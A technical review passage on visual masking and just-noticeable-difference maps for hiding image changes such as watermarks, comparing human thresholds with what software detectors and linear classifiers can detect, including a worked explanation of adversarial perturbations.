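A second experiment reversed the light and dark sides of the aligned edges. Accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing, although the average similarity was almost the same (0.71 instead of 0.70). An added edge that matches the existing one increases the local contrast, while a reversed one reduces it. However, a model that always chose the photograph with the greatest extremes of luminance and contrast reproduced the first experiment but chose wrongly more than half the time when the edges were reversed, so that rule alone does not explain people's choices.

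The observers were three of the authors, and the aligned edges always lay at the strongest contours in pictures of objects. This design gives good evidence that phase matters at such contours, but little evidence about how similarity affects a typical patch of gravel or foliage. In the misaligned trials alone, Rideaux and colleagues found that accuracy fell with similarity in one experiment and rose with it in the other, and neither trend was statistically significant.

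Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, tested both kinds of similarity on outdoor photographs, with a striped target that was always in the centre. They chose patches with a low or a high value of S and divided each group into five levels according to how well the light and dark parts matched those of the target. Thresholds were higher when S was high. Within each group, thresholds fell by 6 to 7 dB, or about half, from the most opposed backgrounds to the best matched. Both earlier findings therefore hold in the same task. A background hides the target more when it shares the target's frequencies and orientations, but less when its phase matches too.

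A matched template does not predict the effect of phase. Its thresholds are lowest when the background neither matches nor opposes the target, because the background then contributes least to the total, and they rise equally on either side. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people differ from the template because they are slightly unsure of the target's position. In a separate test, two of the observers judged whether a clearly visible target was left or right of centre, with a threshold of about 2 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The researchers estimated from this that the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3.4 arcminutes, almost a quarter of the target's 15-arcminute cycle.

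Their revised model uses the highest total from the positions around the centre. On a matched background, the target raises a total that was already high. On an opposed background, a faint target cancels what is there, and the highest total comes from a neighbouring position where the background happens to resemble the target. The model therefore needs a stronger target on opposed backgrounds, as people do.

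However, the predicted difference of about 16 dB is too large, and allowing for realistic internal noise reduces it only to about 10 dB. Zhang and colleagues also found that detectors that ignore phase, as many cells in the visual cortex do, produce a similar asymmetry without any uncertainty about position, so the cause of the asymmetry is less well established than its existence.

A random watermark pattern will reinforce the picture in some places and weaken it in others, so S should be a reasonable guide to how well a region hides the watermark on average. Someone who computes the change from the picture can instead choose its sign at each place, and these experiments suggest that weakening detail is harder to see than strengthening it.

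### Textures, structures and edges

*A Patch-Based Structural Masking Model with an Application to Compression* (Chandler, Gaubatz and Hemami, 2009) compared different kinds of image content at equal contrast. It used 14 patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Four were textures, such as fur and basketwork, and five contained simple edges, such as the edge of a sail. The other five, which the paper called structures, had some recognisable organisation, such as a hand or a flower. The target was the kind of error that image compression produces, with mostly vertical detail at about 4.6 cycles per degree. Four observers saw the clean and distorted patches side by side and had up to seven seconds to choose the distorted one.

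| Contrast of the patch | Threshold on textures | Threshold on structures | Threshold on edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0080 | 0.0082 | 0.0089 |
| 0.64 | 0.123 | 0.075 | 0.029 |

At the lowest contrast, image content hardly affected how much distortion was hidden. At the highest, textures hid about four times as much distortion as edges with the same overall contrast. A gain-control model fitted to the textures greatly overestimated how much distortion high-contrast edges would hide.

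Chandler and colleagues defined a texture partly as content on which existing masking models work well, so it is unsurprising that such a model fitted the textures best. The gap in thresholds is better evidence, because they sorted the patches by eye. The ratio of four is rough, though, because it comes from only 14 patches.

One likely reason for the gap is that an edge leaves flat areas on either side of it. If half of a patch has a pixel value of 98 and the other half 158, the standard deviation is 30, the same as in a strong texture, but neither half contains anything that would hide a change. In *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, Winkler and Süsstrunk found that people use these flat areas. They added noise to the middle of photographs, and their observers reported looking for the spot where it was easiest to see. Accordingly, the best predictor of the visibility threshold was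 the lowest standard deviation in any small square within the central area. For white noise, its correlation with the threshold was 0.95 on logarithmic scales when the squares were about 9 by 9 pixels. This correlation is somewhat inflated, because Winkler and Süsstrunk chose the size of the square using the same data. Still, a region with one smooth area clearly hides less than one would expect from its average contrast.

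Alam, Vilankar and colleagues (2014) mapped masking across 30 photographs in *Local masking in natural images*. They divided each photograph into patches 1.9 degrees wide and measured the threshold for detecting a vertical noise pattern in each patch. Sharpness had a correlation of 0.7 with the thresholds, so it accounted for about half of their variation. The highest correlation among the other simple image features they tested was 0.52, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

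A gain-control model did better, with an average correlation of 0.79. *Visual masking in natural scenes*, a dissertation that analyses thresholds from the same kind of experiment, raises the figure to 0.83, with a typical error of 5.2 dB, or a factor of 1.8. It also adds a correction for patches with recognisable structures, which improved the correlation from 0.68 to 0.77 on a photograph of geckos.

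These results apply to changes in brightness. For the colour channels of photographs, *Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* reports that thresholds correlate relatively strongly with variance, entropy and edge density. A feature that predicts where a grey pattern will be hidden may therefore be a poor guide to where a coloured one will be, and vice versa.

The success of gain-control models suggests that much of what was learned from gratings applies to photographs. Schmittwilken, Haverkamp and Maertens (2025), in *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes*, tested this in reverse, using noise to hide the photograph. Twenty observers traced the edges they could see in 30 photographs, with and without noise. The different kinds of noise interfered with tracing much as they had with isolated laboratory edges at 0.5 and 3 cycles per degree, but not as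 they had with finer edges at 9 cycles per degree.

However, photographs cannot completely replace gratings. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* describes a gain-control model that was tuned to people's quality ratings of a large set of natural images but failed to reproduce basic masking between different gratings. A photograph mixes so many components that a model can predict the overall result while getting individual effects wrong.

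### Measuring texture complexity

To find good hiding places automatically, engineers often compute a measure of texture complexity. Local variance and local entropy are the variance and entropy of the pixel values in a small window. Edge density is the share of places where brightness changes abruptly. Regularity is how well one part of a region predicts another, and can be measured, for example, by the correlation between the region and a shifted copy of itself.

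These measures can disagree completely. Suppose half the pixels in a 64 by 64 patch have the value 98 and the other half have the value 158. The pixels can form a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide or eight pixels wide, or they can be in random order. The table counts an edge wherever two neighbouring pixels differ.

| | Checkerboard, 1-pixel squares | Checkerboard, 8-pixel squares | Same pixels shuffled |
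|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Pixel entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Edge density | 100% | 11% | about 50% |
| Correlation with a copy shifted by 16 pixels | 1 | 1 | about 0 |

Variance and entropy are the same for all three patches. The fine checkerboard is the most complex by edge density and the coarse one the least, although both follow the same simple rule. Only the correlation separates the predictable patterns from the unpredictable one. The results also depend on the window size. With windows of 5 by 5 pixels, the local variance is zero inside every square of the coarse checkerboard and about 900 everywhere in the fine one.

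A viewer can work out the rest of a checkerboard from one corner, so a change to it breaks a known pattern. The shuffled pixels have no such pattern, and experiments on entropy masking suggest that they would hide more from a new viewer. The thresholds measured by Chandler and colleagues also support this. When the researchers ordered the patches by eye, the thresholds generally rose from the simplest edges to the most complex textures.

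Shuffling a checkerboard changes its spatial frequencies as well as its predictability. At 60 pixels per degree, the main frequency is about 42 cycles per degree for the fine checkerboard, where the eye is barely sensitive, and about 5 for the coarse one. The shuffled patch contains all frequencies. A target at 4 cycles per degree should therefore be easy to see on the fine checkerboard, even for someone who has never seen a checkerboard. Comparing thresholds on these patches would not show how much of any difference came from predictability. For this reason, Watson and colleagues varied what the observer knew while using the same kind of noise.

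Measuring the background alone is not enough to determine how much it hides, because similarity and phase also depend on the added pattern. A complexity score can identify promising regions, but a region that hides one watermark may leave another visible.

### Distance, gaze, time and comparison

The natural-image experiments tested people under very different conditions.

| Experiment | What observers knew about the target's position | Viewing time | Clean version of the same background |
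|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian and colleagues | Always in the centre | 0.25 seconds | Not shown |
| Rideaux and colleagues | Could be anywhere in either photograph | 0.2 seconds | Not shown |
| Chandler and colleagues | Somewhere in a small patch | Up to 7 seconds | Beside the altered one |
| Winkler and Süsstrunk | Around the middle of the picture | No limit | On screen throughout |

Viewing distance changes the spatial frequency of both the picture and the alteration. Winkler and Süsstrunk found that, on a screen viewed at 30 pixels per degree, noise between 5 and 10 cycles per degree was visible at a lower energy than white noise, while noise between 10 and 20 needed a higher energy. Doubling the viewing distance therefore moves noise from the more visible range into the less visible one. Moving closer or zooming in has the opposite effect. The texture and the noise grow together, so their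 frequencies still match, but the viewer becomes more sensitive to the noise and can examine small gaps in the texture.

How much better a busy background hides noise also depends on the noise's frequency. In Winkler and Süsstrunk's fits, a tenfold increase in the lowest local standard deviation raised the detection threshold about fivefold for the coarser noise but only about threefold for the finer noise. Because viewing distance changes the frequency that reaches the eye, a map of hiding places made for one distance may be wrong at another.

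Gaze matters because, as Zhang and colleagues note, spatial resolution falls and uncertainty about position increases away from the point where a person is looking. Sebastian and colleagues placed the target where their observers were looking. Rideaux and colleagues had observers search for a target and found thresholds about ten times as high. They attribute part of this gap to the search, but the two studies also used different targets and photographs, so the gap may not be due to gaze alone.

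People searching a picture may also stop too soon. *Satisfaction of search* (2026) reports evidence of this from a task in which observers looked for up to two semi-transparent faces in forest and jungle scenes. A change that goes unnoticed in casual viewing may still be easily visible to someone who inspects that exact spot.

With more time, a viewer can look at more places and learn the background. None of these experiments varied viewing time alone, so comparing results at a quarter of a second with results at seven seconds does not show how much the extra time helps.

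Sebastian and colleagues consider side-by-side comparison an unnatural advantage, because people rarely see the same scene with and without the target. Rideaux and colleagues likewise used two different photographs, so that observers could not merely spot the difference. For hidden changes, the right test depends on who will look at the picture. Visitors to a website may see only the watermarked version, but a photographer checking the watermark, or anyone who finds an unmarked copy, can compare the two.

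Having the original in view may also alter how quickly thresholds rise with background contrast. Winkler and Süsstrunk showed the original throughout, and for white noise their thresholds followed power laws with exponents of 0.67 and 0.74. These are closer to the exponent of 0.65 measured for well-learned patterns than to the nearly linear rise that Sebastian and colleagues found with patches that were new on every trial. The two experiments used different targets and measures of contrast, so this is only weak evidence that busy regions lose some of their advantage in hiding changes when the viewer can check them against the original.

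## Computing how much change each part of an image can hide

Each of these experiments gives thresholds for a few targets on a limited set of backgrounds. An engineer altering a new photograph needs a threshold estimate for every part of it. A just-noticeable-difference (JND) map provides these estimates, calculated with a formula. Some maps have one value for each pixel, while others have one for each spatial frequency within a small block, which suits image compression, where much of this work began.

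### Thresholds for block frequencies

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each. The transform expresses the block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a uniform patch through broad stripes to fine checks, and the weights are called coefficients. To save space, JPEG divides each coefficient by a step size q and rounds to the nearest integer, so the decoded coefficient can be wrong by up to q/2.

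The JPEG standard leaves the 64 step sizes to the user. Watson (1993), in *DCT quantization matrices visually optimized for individual images*, worked out how to choose them for a particular picture, and his shorter paper *DCTune* (1993) gave the method its name. It starts from a base threshold t for each pattern, the smallest coefficient that people can detect on plain grey. DCTune first adjusts this for the brightness of the block, replacing t with

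t × (B / 128)^0.649,

where B is the block's average pixel value. In a block with an average of 64, a base threshold of 4 falls to about 2.6.

The next adjustment is for contrast masking. If the original block already contains the pattern with a coefficient c, the masked threshold is

m = max(t, |c|^0.7 × t^0.3).

If the base threshold is 4 and the coefficient is 64, the masked threshold is 64^0.7 × 4^0.3, or about 18.4 × 1.52. This is about 28, seven times the base. A coefficient of 4 or less leaves the threshold at 4. Watson took the form of the rule from Legge and Foley, whose exponent for gratings was 0.62, and called 0.7 a typical empirical value.

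In *DCT Basis Function Visibility* (1994), Watson, Solomon and colleagues then tested the rule on the DCT patterns themselves, using one pattern as the target and the same or another pattern as the mask. The best-fitting exponent was 0.32 in the original rule and 0.40 in a revised one. With a base threshold of 4, changing the exponent from 0.7 to 0.4 makes a large difference.

| Coefficient in the original | Threshold with exponent 0.7 | Threshold with exponent 0.4 |
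|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| 64 | 27.9 | 12.1 |
| 256 | 73.5 | 21.1 |

In the experiment, masks of nearby frequencies also raised thresholds. The 1993 rule leaves this out, because it lets a coefficient affect only its own threshold (apart from the block's average brightness, which affects all of them). A model with no masking had a typical error of 4.3 dB. The 1993 rule reduced this only to 4.1 dB, and adding masking between frequencies reduced it to 3.0 dB. However, 12 of the 15 combinations used different patterns as target and mask, which favoured the revised model, and Solomon was the only observer. The 1993 rule's exponent of 0.7 overstates the masking within each coefficient, while the rule ignores the masking from its neighbours. These two faults should partly cancel in a real texture, where many coefficients are large at once.

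### Adding up errors across blocks

Errors that are too small to see in any one block may be visible together. DCTune therefore divides each rounding error by its masked threshold, which expresses it in JNDs, and combines the resulting values d for one pattern over all blocks:

p = (Σ |d|^4)^(1/4).

An exponent of 1 would add the errors, and a very large one would count only the biggest. Watson chose 4 because experiments with several gratings at once had given about that value. The usual explanation is that each error gives the viewer a separate chance to notice something.

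An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 1,024 blocks. If each has an error of half a JND, p is 0.5 × 1,024^(1/4), or 2.8, although no single error would be visible alone. To reduce p to 1, every error must shrink to 0.18 JND. Watson applied the method to Lena, a standard test portrait, with p = 1 as the target. The step sizes were 14% to 32% of those that would hide each error separately on plain grey. Masking had raised many of the thresholds, but pooling reduced the permitted errors by more.

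For the picture as a whole, DCTune takes the largest of the 64 values of p. Watson thought an exponent of about 4 was more realistic here too, but he used the maximum because it was much easier to compute. With an exponent of 4, 64 patterns at 1 JND each would combine to 2.8 rather than 1. But nobody can inspect every block at once, so a formula that counts every block as a chance to notice a change may be too strict for a large picture. Watson described the result at p = 1 as essentially free of visible loss under the viewing conditions he had assumed.

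### A limit for every pixel

Pixel maps need no transform. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, who used such a map to limit an adversarial perturbation, give the most common formula as

JND = TM + LA − C × min(TM, LA).

The limit on how much change part of an image can hide is TM + LA − C × min(TM, LA). TM is texture masking, the change that local detail can hide. LA is luminance adaptation, the change that goes unseen on a flat area of the same brightness. The two effects overlap, so the formula subtracts a fraction C, set to 0.3, of the smaller one. If TM is 8 and LA is 4, the limit is 8 + 4 − 0.3 × 4, or 10.8 grey levels.

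This way of combining them comes from *Perceptually adaptive hybrid video encoding based on just-noticeable-distortion profile* (2003). An earlier model by Chou and Li took the larger of the two, which would give 8. *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation* (Wu, Shi and Lin, 2019) gives C as 0.25, which raises the limit only from 10.8 to 11, so the exact value of C matters little.

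Wu, Qi and Shi (2012), in *Self-similarity based structural regularity for just noticeable difference estimation*, compute LA from the average brightness B around the pixel. For B below 127, LA is 20 − 17√(B/127), and above that it rises in a straight line from 3 to 6. The limit is therefore 20 grey levels in a flat black area, 3 in a mid-grey one and 6 in a white one. The 2019 survey and the paper by Wang and colleagues both print 17 in place of 20 in the first part of the formula, presumably a misprint. With 17, LA falls almost to zero just below a brightness of 127 and jumps to about 3 just above it, so code written from either paper would allow almost no change in a flat area just below that level.

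Pixel maps and DCTune adjust for dark regions in opposite directions. At a brightness of 32, LA is 11.5, nearly four times its value at mid-grey, whereas DCTune's brightness adjustment cuts the base threshold to about 40% of its mid-grey value. This is partly because DCTune's basic formula treats pixel values as proportional to luminance. On an ordinary display, one grey level is a smaller step in luminance near black than near white, so a dark area can hide a change of more grey levels than the formula predicts.

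The simplest texture masking (TM) formula in the survey takes the largest brightness difference across the pixel in four directions and multiplies it by 0.115. A long straight edge between areas of brightness 98 and 158 has a difference of 60, so TM is 6.9. If the same two values appear in random order, many differences cancel and TM averages only about 4. On a checkerboard of single pixels, TM is zero because the pixels on opposite sides always match. The clean edge therefore gets the highest limit of the three, although Chandler and colleagues found that strong edges hide far less change than textures of equal contrast.

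### Separating edges and patterns from disordered texture

Researchers later tried to correct this error. A 2005 model by Yang and colleagues lowers TM wherever an edge detector finds a strong edge. In the examples that Wu and colleagues examined in 2012, this protected the main outlines but moved much of the added noise to weaker edges, such as the outline of a face. In *Just noticeable difference for images with decomposition model* (2010), Liu, Lin and colleagues instead split the image into components to separate edge masking from texture masking, and cited entropy masking as the reason.

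Separating edges from textures does not distinguish regular textures, such as stripes or woven cloth, from irregular ones. Wu and colleagues argued that regular textures hide little because they are predictable. They illustrated this with four images that had equal numbers of black and white pixels in different arrangements. The same noise was easy to see in the two regular images and hard to see in the other two. As with the shuffled checkerboard, the arrangements also differed in spatial frequency, so the demonstration does not show that regularity alone made the difference.

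Their 2012 model compares the small patch around a pixel with other patches in a region of 21 by 21 pixels. It then averages the brightness differences between the central pixel and the others, giving the most weight to pixels whose surroundings look most like its own. In a striped pattern, the closest matches have the same brightness as the central pixel, so the average difference is small and the limit is low. Disordered texture has no close matches, so pixels of different brightness get more of the weight and the limit rises.

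The survey describes a later version based on entropy. This version predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the prediction error. It then encodes how each error compares with those around it, and measures the entropy of the codes in the same 21 by 21 region. Unlike pixel entropy, this measure depends on how the pixels are arranged, so it can distinguish stripes from a random arrangement of the same values.

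Both measures depend only on the picture, but entropy masking weakens as a viewer learns the background. A limit on changes that suits someone who sees a photograph of a gravel path once may therefore be too high for someone who sees it every day.

### Maps learned from viewing tests

A neural network could learn the limits from examples instead of formulas, but Wu, Ji and Wu say in *Unsupervised Deep Learning for Just Noticeable Difference Estimation* that nobody can build a large dataset with a measured threshold for every pixel. Most learned models use judgments of whole pictures instead. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) predict a degraded version of the picture that is only just indistinguishable from the original, then use the difference between the two as the map. *Rethinking and Conceptualizing Just Noticeable Difference Estimation by Residual Learning* (2024) takes the same approach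 with a network trained on versions selected in viewing tests.

*Transferring from distortion to perception oriented optimization* (2025) extends the method to the errors that neural networks make. Its dataset has 500 photographs and 4,500 degraded versions produced by autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images. Twenty volunteers judged which differences were noticeable. The resulting model generates pictures that are only just indistinguishable from the originals, and these serve as training targets for networks that enlarge or compress images.

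Viewers in such tests see all the changes at once, so their judgments already reflect any pooling across the picture. But they judge only one pattern of changes between two pictures, with a particular sign at each pixel. Another pattern with changes of the same size at each pixel may be more visible, since Rideaux and colleagues found that reversing an added edge could make it much harder to see. Learned models may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of image, a weakness that *MetaJND* (2024) attributes to their need for large amounts of training data.

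Researchers still use formulas to compute these limits. *JND-Guided Light-Weight Neural Pre-Filter for Perceptual Image Coding* (2025) compares four models that set a threshold for each frequency within a block of the image. The most complete one multiplies a base threshold by factors for brightness, contrast masking and how much a region attracts attention. For watermarks, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses a per-pixel map derived from Chou and Li's, which allows about five times as much change in blue as in green.

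Other recent work applies the idea of a JND to machines. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) used more than 489,000 images to measure the smallest change that models which take both pictures and text can perceive. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) estimates how far a network's internal features can change before its performance suffers. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Token Compression in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a definition that covers people and machines alike. The JND is the largest change Δ to an input x that satisfies

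D(r(x), r(x + Δ)) ≤ ε,

where r is the response of the person or model, D measures the difference between two responses and ε is the tolerance. For a person, D is a difference in perception, and for a model that controls a robot it is a difference in the robot's action. Because r differs between them, a limit computed for the person places no bound on the change in the robot's action.

### Testing the maps

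In the usual test, described in *A Perceptual Distinguishability Predictor For JND-Noise-Contaminated Images*, researchers add random noise in proportion to the map and check whether people can tell the noisy image from the original. To compare several maps, they scale the noise so that every version has the same PSNR. The map that puts the most noise where people do not see it should then give the best-looking picture.

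Wu and two colleagues report such a comparison in their survey. Twenty-six viewers compared one original with five noisy versions and scored the difference from 0 (indistinguishable) to 3 (the original is far better). The 2013 model based on entropy had the best average, 0.34. The two block-frequency models scored 0.76 and 1.01, Chou and Li's pixel model 1.13, and Yang's edge-protecting version of it 1.38. The test used only one image, and Wu and both colleagues had helped develop the winning model.

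In the 2012 study, 15 viewers scored versions of ten images, giving 3 points to the best version and 1 to the worst. When the noise followed only the texture-masking term, the new model averaged 2.46, compared with 1.99 for Yang's and 1.67 for Chou and Li's. Its lead was smaller with the complete maps, where it averaged 2.43, compared with 2.13 for Chou and Li's and 2.05 for a block-frequency model.

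These comparisons show which map distributes noise best, but not whether its limits are correct. Because the researchers rescale the noise, a map whose limits were all twice as high as they should be would produce the same test picture. In the survey's test, a PSNR of 27.7 dB corresponds to a typical change of 10.5 grey levels, and some viewers could see a difference between even the best version and the original.

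A stricter test compares predicted thresholds with measured ones. Liu and Allebach's *Near-Threshold Perceptual Distortion Prediction Based on Optimal Structure Classification* does this for the 1,080 patches that Alam and colleagues had measured. Liu and Allebach's own model sorts small blocks into ten classes, such as flat areas, edges and textures, and weights the frequencies differently in each class. They fitted and tested the models on separate groups of patches.

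| Model | Typical error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 7.16 dB | 2.3 |
| Watson and Solomon's gain-control model | 6.65 dB | 2.2 |
| Regression on 14 image features | 4.56 dB | 1.7 |
| Liu and Allebach's model | 4.42 dB | 1.7 |

Sorting the blocks by structure gave a much smaller error than Watson and Solomon's model, but hardly smaller than a regression without classes, so the classes may not be the reason. The error of Liu and Allebach's model was 2.83 dB on flat patches, 3.54 dB on strong textures and 10.83 dB (a factor of about 3.5) on dark patches. They found that dark patches that looked very similar could have completely different measured thresholds. No formula based on the picture alone could predict such differences. The comparison did not include the pixel formulas of Chou and Li or of Yang.

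Because the model has an average error of 4.42 dB, designers need a safety margin. If the errors are normally distributed and the model is right on average, a change placed exactly at the predicted threshold is above the true threshold in half of the patches. Keeping it below that threshold in about 98% of them takes a margin of two standard deviations, or 8.8 dB, which reduces the change to 36% of the predicted value.

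Some researchers have looked for training data other than measured thresholds. *Learning Local Distortion Visibility From Image Quality Data-sets* (Kottayil, Valenzise and colleagues, 2018) trains a network only on people's quality ratings. The network predicted measured thresholds about as well as models fitted to threshold data. Wolski (2017) presents 557 image pairs, and 15 to 20 observers marked the visible distortions by hand in 296 of them. Existing models worked well on simple stimuli but less well on complex pictures, because they did not account for the effect of image content.

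### From separate thresholds to a whole picture

Watson's examples assumed a fixed viewing distance, with 32 pixels per degree, which means viewing a 256-pixel image from about seven times its height. For block-frequency maps, the survey gives the threshold at a spatial frequency of w cycles per degree as proportional to

e^(0.18w) / (1.33 + 0.11w).

The threshold for seeing a change is about three times as high at 16 cycles per degree as at 8. Halving the viewing distance turns a pattern of 16 cycles per degree into one of 8, so a change that was exactly at the threshold is then about three times the threshold.

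Viewers also differ in how small a change they can see. Lin, Hosu and colleagues (2020) treat the just-noticeable difference (JND) of a compressed picture as a distribution, and predict what share of people will see no difference at each level of compression. Most JND maps give only one value for each location in the image. If that value is the median threshold, half of viewers can see a change that reaches it.

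The limits also depend on the pattern of the change, which a pixel map leaves out. Suppose the limit is 10.8 for every pixel in an 8 by 8 block. If every pixel changes by that amount with a random sign, the change is spread over all 64 DCT coefficients, at about 10.8 each. If every pixel becomes brighter by 10.8, the coefficient for average brightness changes by 86 and the others do not change. Both changes stay within the map's limits, but the second produces a pale square. In the 1994 experiment, Solomon needed only about a quarter as much contrast to detect a uniform square as to detect the finest stripes.

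Pixel formulas also lack pooling like DCTune's, so the limit at a given place is the same whether one small patch changes or the whole picture does. If the exponent of 4 holds, a change to 10,000 equally sensitive patches becomes visible at a tenth of the strength needed for a change to one. A watermark that reaches the limit everywhere may therefore be plainly visible, even though it never exceeds that limit.

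## What a model can detect in texture that a person cannot

Of the three kinds of masking, only noise masking limits every observer, including software. A designer who uses a just-noticeable-difference map to hide a change from software assumes that texture masks changes for software as it does for people.

### The three kinds of masking in a program

Noise masking affects programs as well as people because the random variation is part of the image, so it alters the evidence of any observer that does not already have the background. A program that has the original can subtract it, which removes the texture that would mask the change.

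Contrast masking need not affect a program as it affects a person. Lower gain hides a target from a person because the response to the target shrinks while the noise inside the visual system stays the same. If a target changes a response by 2 units and the internal noise has a standard deviation of 1, d-prime is 2, and halving the gain reduces it to 1. A program has almost no internal noise. Rounding pixels to whole grey levels adds an error with a standard deviation of only about 0.29 levels, and later calculations usually add far less. If the program divides all its responses by ten, the target's effect and the variation that could obscure it shrink by the same factor. Training may still give a network something like gain control, but only tests on that network can establish this.

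Entropy masking weakens with training. Observers in an experiment by Watson and colleagues needed hundreds of trials to learn one fixed noise pattern, whereas a program can store a pattern exactly after one exposure. But training on millions of photographs does not let a program predict where the stones lie in a new picture of gravel, just as a person's experience of gravel does not. If the program lacks the original picture, this uncertainty has the same effect as random variation.

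### Adding up a faint pattern

Random variation hides less from a program than one might expect, because a program can combine faint evidence from every pixel. Suppose that a pattern adds or subtracts *a* grey levels at each of N pixels, with signs that look random. The texture's pixel values vary independently around a known average, with a standard deviation of s. A matched-template observer subtracts the average, multiplies each pixel by the pattern's sign there (+1 or −1) and adds up the products. The pattern contributes +a at every pixel, so it raises the total by aN. The texture's contributions partly cancel. Their variances add, which gives the total a standard deviation of s√N. Therefore

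d-prime = aN / (s√N) = a√N / s.

If a texture has a standard deviation of 20 grey levels and the change is one grey level, a single pixel gives a d-prime of 0.05, which is almost useless. A whole image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, gives 224 / 20, or 11.2. With its criterion halfway between the two averages, the observer would misjudge about one image in 100 million. Even a patch of 23 by 23 pixels gives a d-prime of 1.15, enough for 79% correct in a two-display test.

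Wu and colleagues' pixel formula allows a change of at least three grey levels at every pixel, so this pattern stays well within its limits. A person could not repeat the calculation, because it requires the correct sign at 50,176 pixels. To detect even a simple striped target that they knew well, people needed about 2.8 times the amplitude that a template did.

The figure of 11.2 depends on assumptions that seldom all hold. Relaxing them one at a time has very different effects.

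| What the detector has to work with | D-prime |
|---|---|
| Exact pattern, independent pixels | 11.2 |
| Unknown pattern, exact standard deviation of the texture | 0.40 |
| Exact pattern, but pattern and texture are both uniform within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels | 1.4 |
| Exact fine pattern, and a texture in which each pixel is predictable to within about 5 levels | about 45 |
| Weights unrelated to the pattern | about 0.05 |

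A program that doesn't know the pattern can only measure the extra variance. Its d-prime is (a² / s²) × √(N/2), which is 0.40 here, and it would need 800 times as many pixels to reach 11.2. In practice the result would be worse, because the pattern raises the standard deviation only from 20 to 20.025, and the standard deviations of two photographs of gravel differ by much more than that. Keeping a faint pattern secret therefore hides it better than the texture does, provided an opponent cannot try all the possibilities. With a million candidate patterns, the highest total from a wrong candidate would be only about five standard deviations above average, whereas the right one would average 11.2.

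Correlation between pixels can help or hurt the detector. If the texture has one random value per block and the pattern has one sign per block, the detector has only 784 independent values to add up, and d-prime is √784 / 20, or 1.4. A fine pattern on the same blocky texture would be obvious to a program, because nothing else varies within a block. More generally, for a normally distributed texture and a fine random pattern, d-prime is about a√N / σ, where σ is the typical error in predicting each pixel from all the others. A fine pattern is therefore easier to detect in a more predictable texture. A texture hides a pattern from a template best when it has strong random variation at the pattern's own frequencies and orientations, which is also what Sebastian and colleagues found for people.

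The weights of a model not trained for the task do not match the pattern. For a detector that adds up weighted pixels, d-prime is the original 11.2 multiplied by the correlation between the weights and the pattern. If the weights and the pattern are unrelated, this correlation is typically about 1/√N, or 1/224, which cancels the whole benefit of adding up pixels.

### Networks trained to find a known pattern

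In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, Reith and Wandell (2019) measured how closely a trained network could match the sensitivity of an ideal observer that knew the exact pattern and the noise statistics. They simulated a camera that captured about 300 photons per pixel, with independent noise at each pixel. For each pattern and contrast, they trained a separate ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 300,000 examples.

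With stripes, the network was on average only 3% less sensitive than the ideal observer, and with faces it was about 6% less sensitive. For disks, sensitivity grew roughly with the square root of the area, as the formula predicts. The network also matched the ideal observer when the target could appear in any of 16 places, although this uncertainty halved the sensitivity of both.

When Reith and Wandell shuffled the pixels of the stripes into an irregular pattern, the ideal observer did as well as before, but the network's sensitivity dropped to about 30% of the ideal. They attribute this to the network applying the same small filters everywhere, which suits repeating patterns. Many watermarks look like shuffled pixels. With the same loss, d-prime in the earlier example would drop from 11.2 to about 3.4, which is still enough to detect the pattern reliably. The figure could be different for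 natural textures, since the experiment used only independent noise.

### From a faint pattern to a wrong answer

An attacker can get around the problem of unrelated weights by fitting the pattern to the weights. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy set out the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and chooses a label according to whether the score is positive. The attacker may change each pixel by at most e. To raise the score as far as possible, he adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever it is negative. Each pixel then contributes e × |wᵢ|, so the score shifts by

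e × Σ |wᵢ|.

If all 50,176 weights are either +0.01 or −0.01 and e is one grey level, the attack shifts the score by 502. The same change with random signs would typically shift it by about 2. The independent texture in the earlier example makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 45, so the attack moves it by 11.2 standard deviations. This equals the earlier d-prime because the calculation is the same, except that the attacker now matches the pattern to the weights. As *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains, the shift can grow in proportion to the number of pixels while the largest change to any one pixel stays the same.

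A perturbation shifts a linear classifier's score by an amount that depends only on the weights and the perturbation, not on the original image. The classifier therefore has no contrast masking, so the same perturbation shifts its score as much on clear sky as on gravel.

Whether the label changes depends on the image's original score. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary between two labels is the size of the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights. In the example, reaching the boundary from a score of −100 takes an L2 change of about 45, or 0.2 grey levels per pixel. Changing a fifth of the pixels by one level each would shift the score by the same amount.

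The argument applies to deep networks, which are not linear, only if they behave almost linearly close to a given image. In 2016 *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* described near-linearity as the generally accepted explanation for why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by finding exactly where a network's behaviour changes along a line from an image to its altered version. The networks were clearly non-linear even over small changes, and more so in the direction of the attack than in a random one. This is good evidence against the explanation for deep networks, but it does not affect the result for linear classifiers. Because deep networks are non-linear, their response to a perturbation can also depend on the background, so some may show masking.

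### Giving models the masking tests

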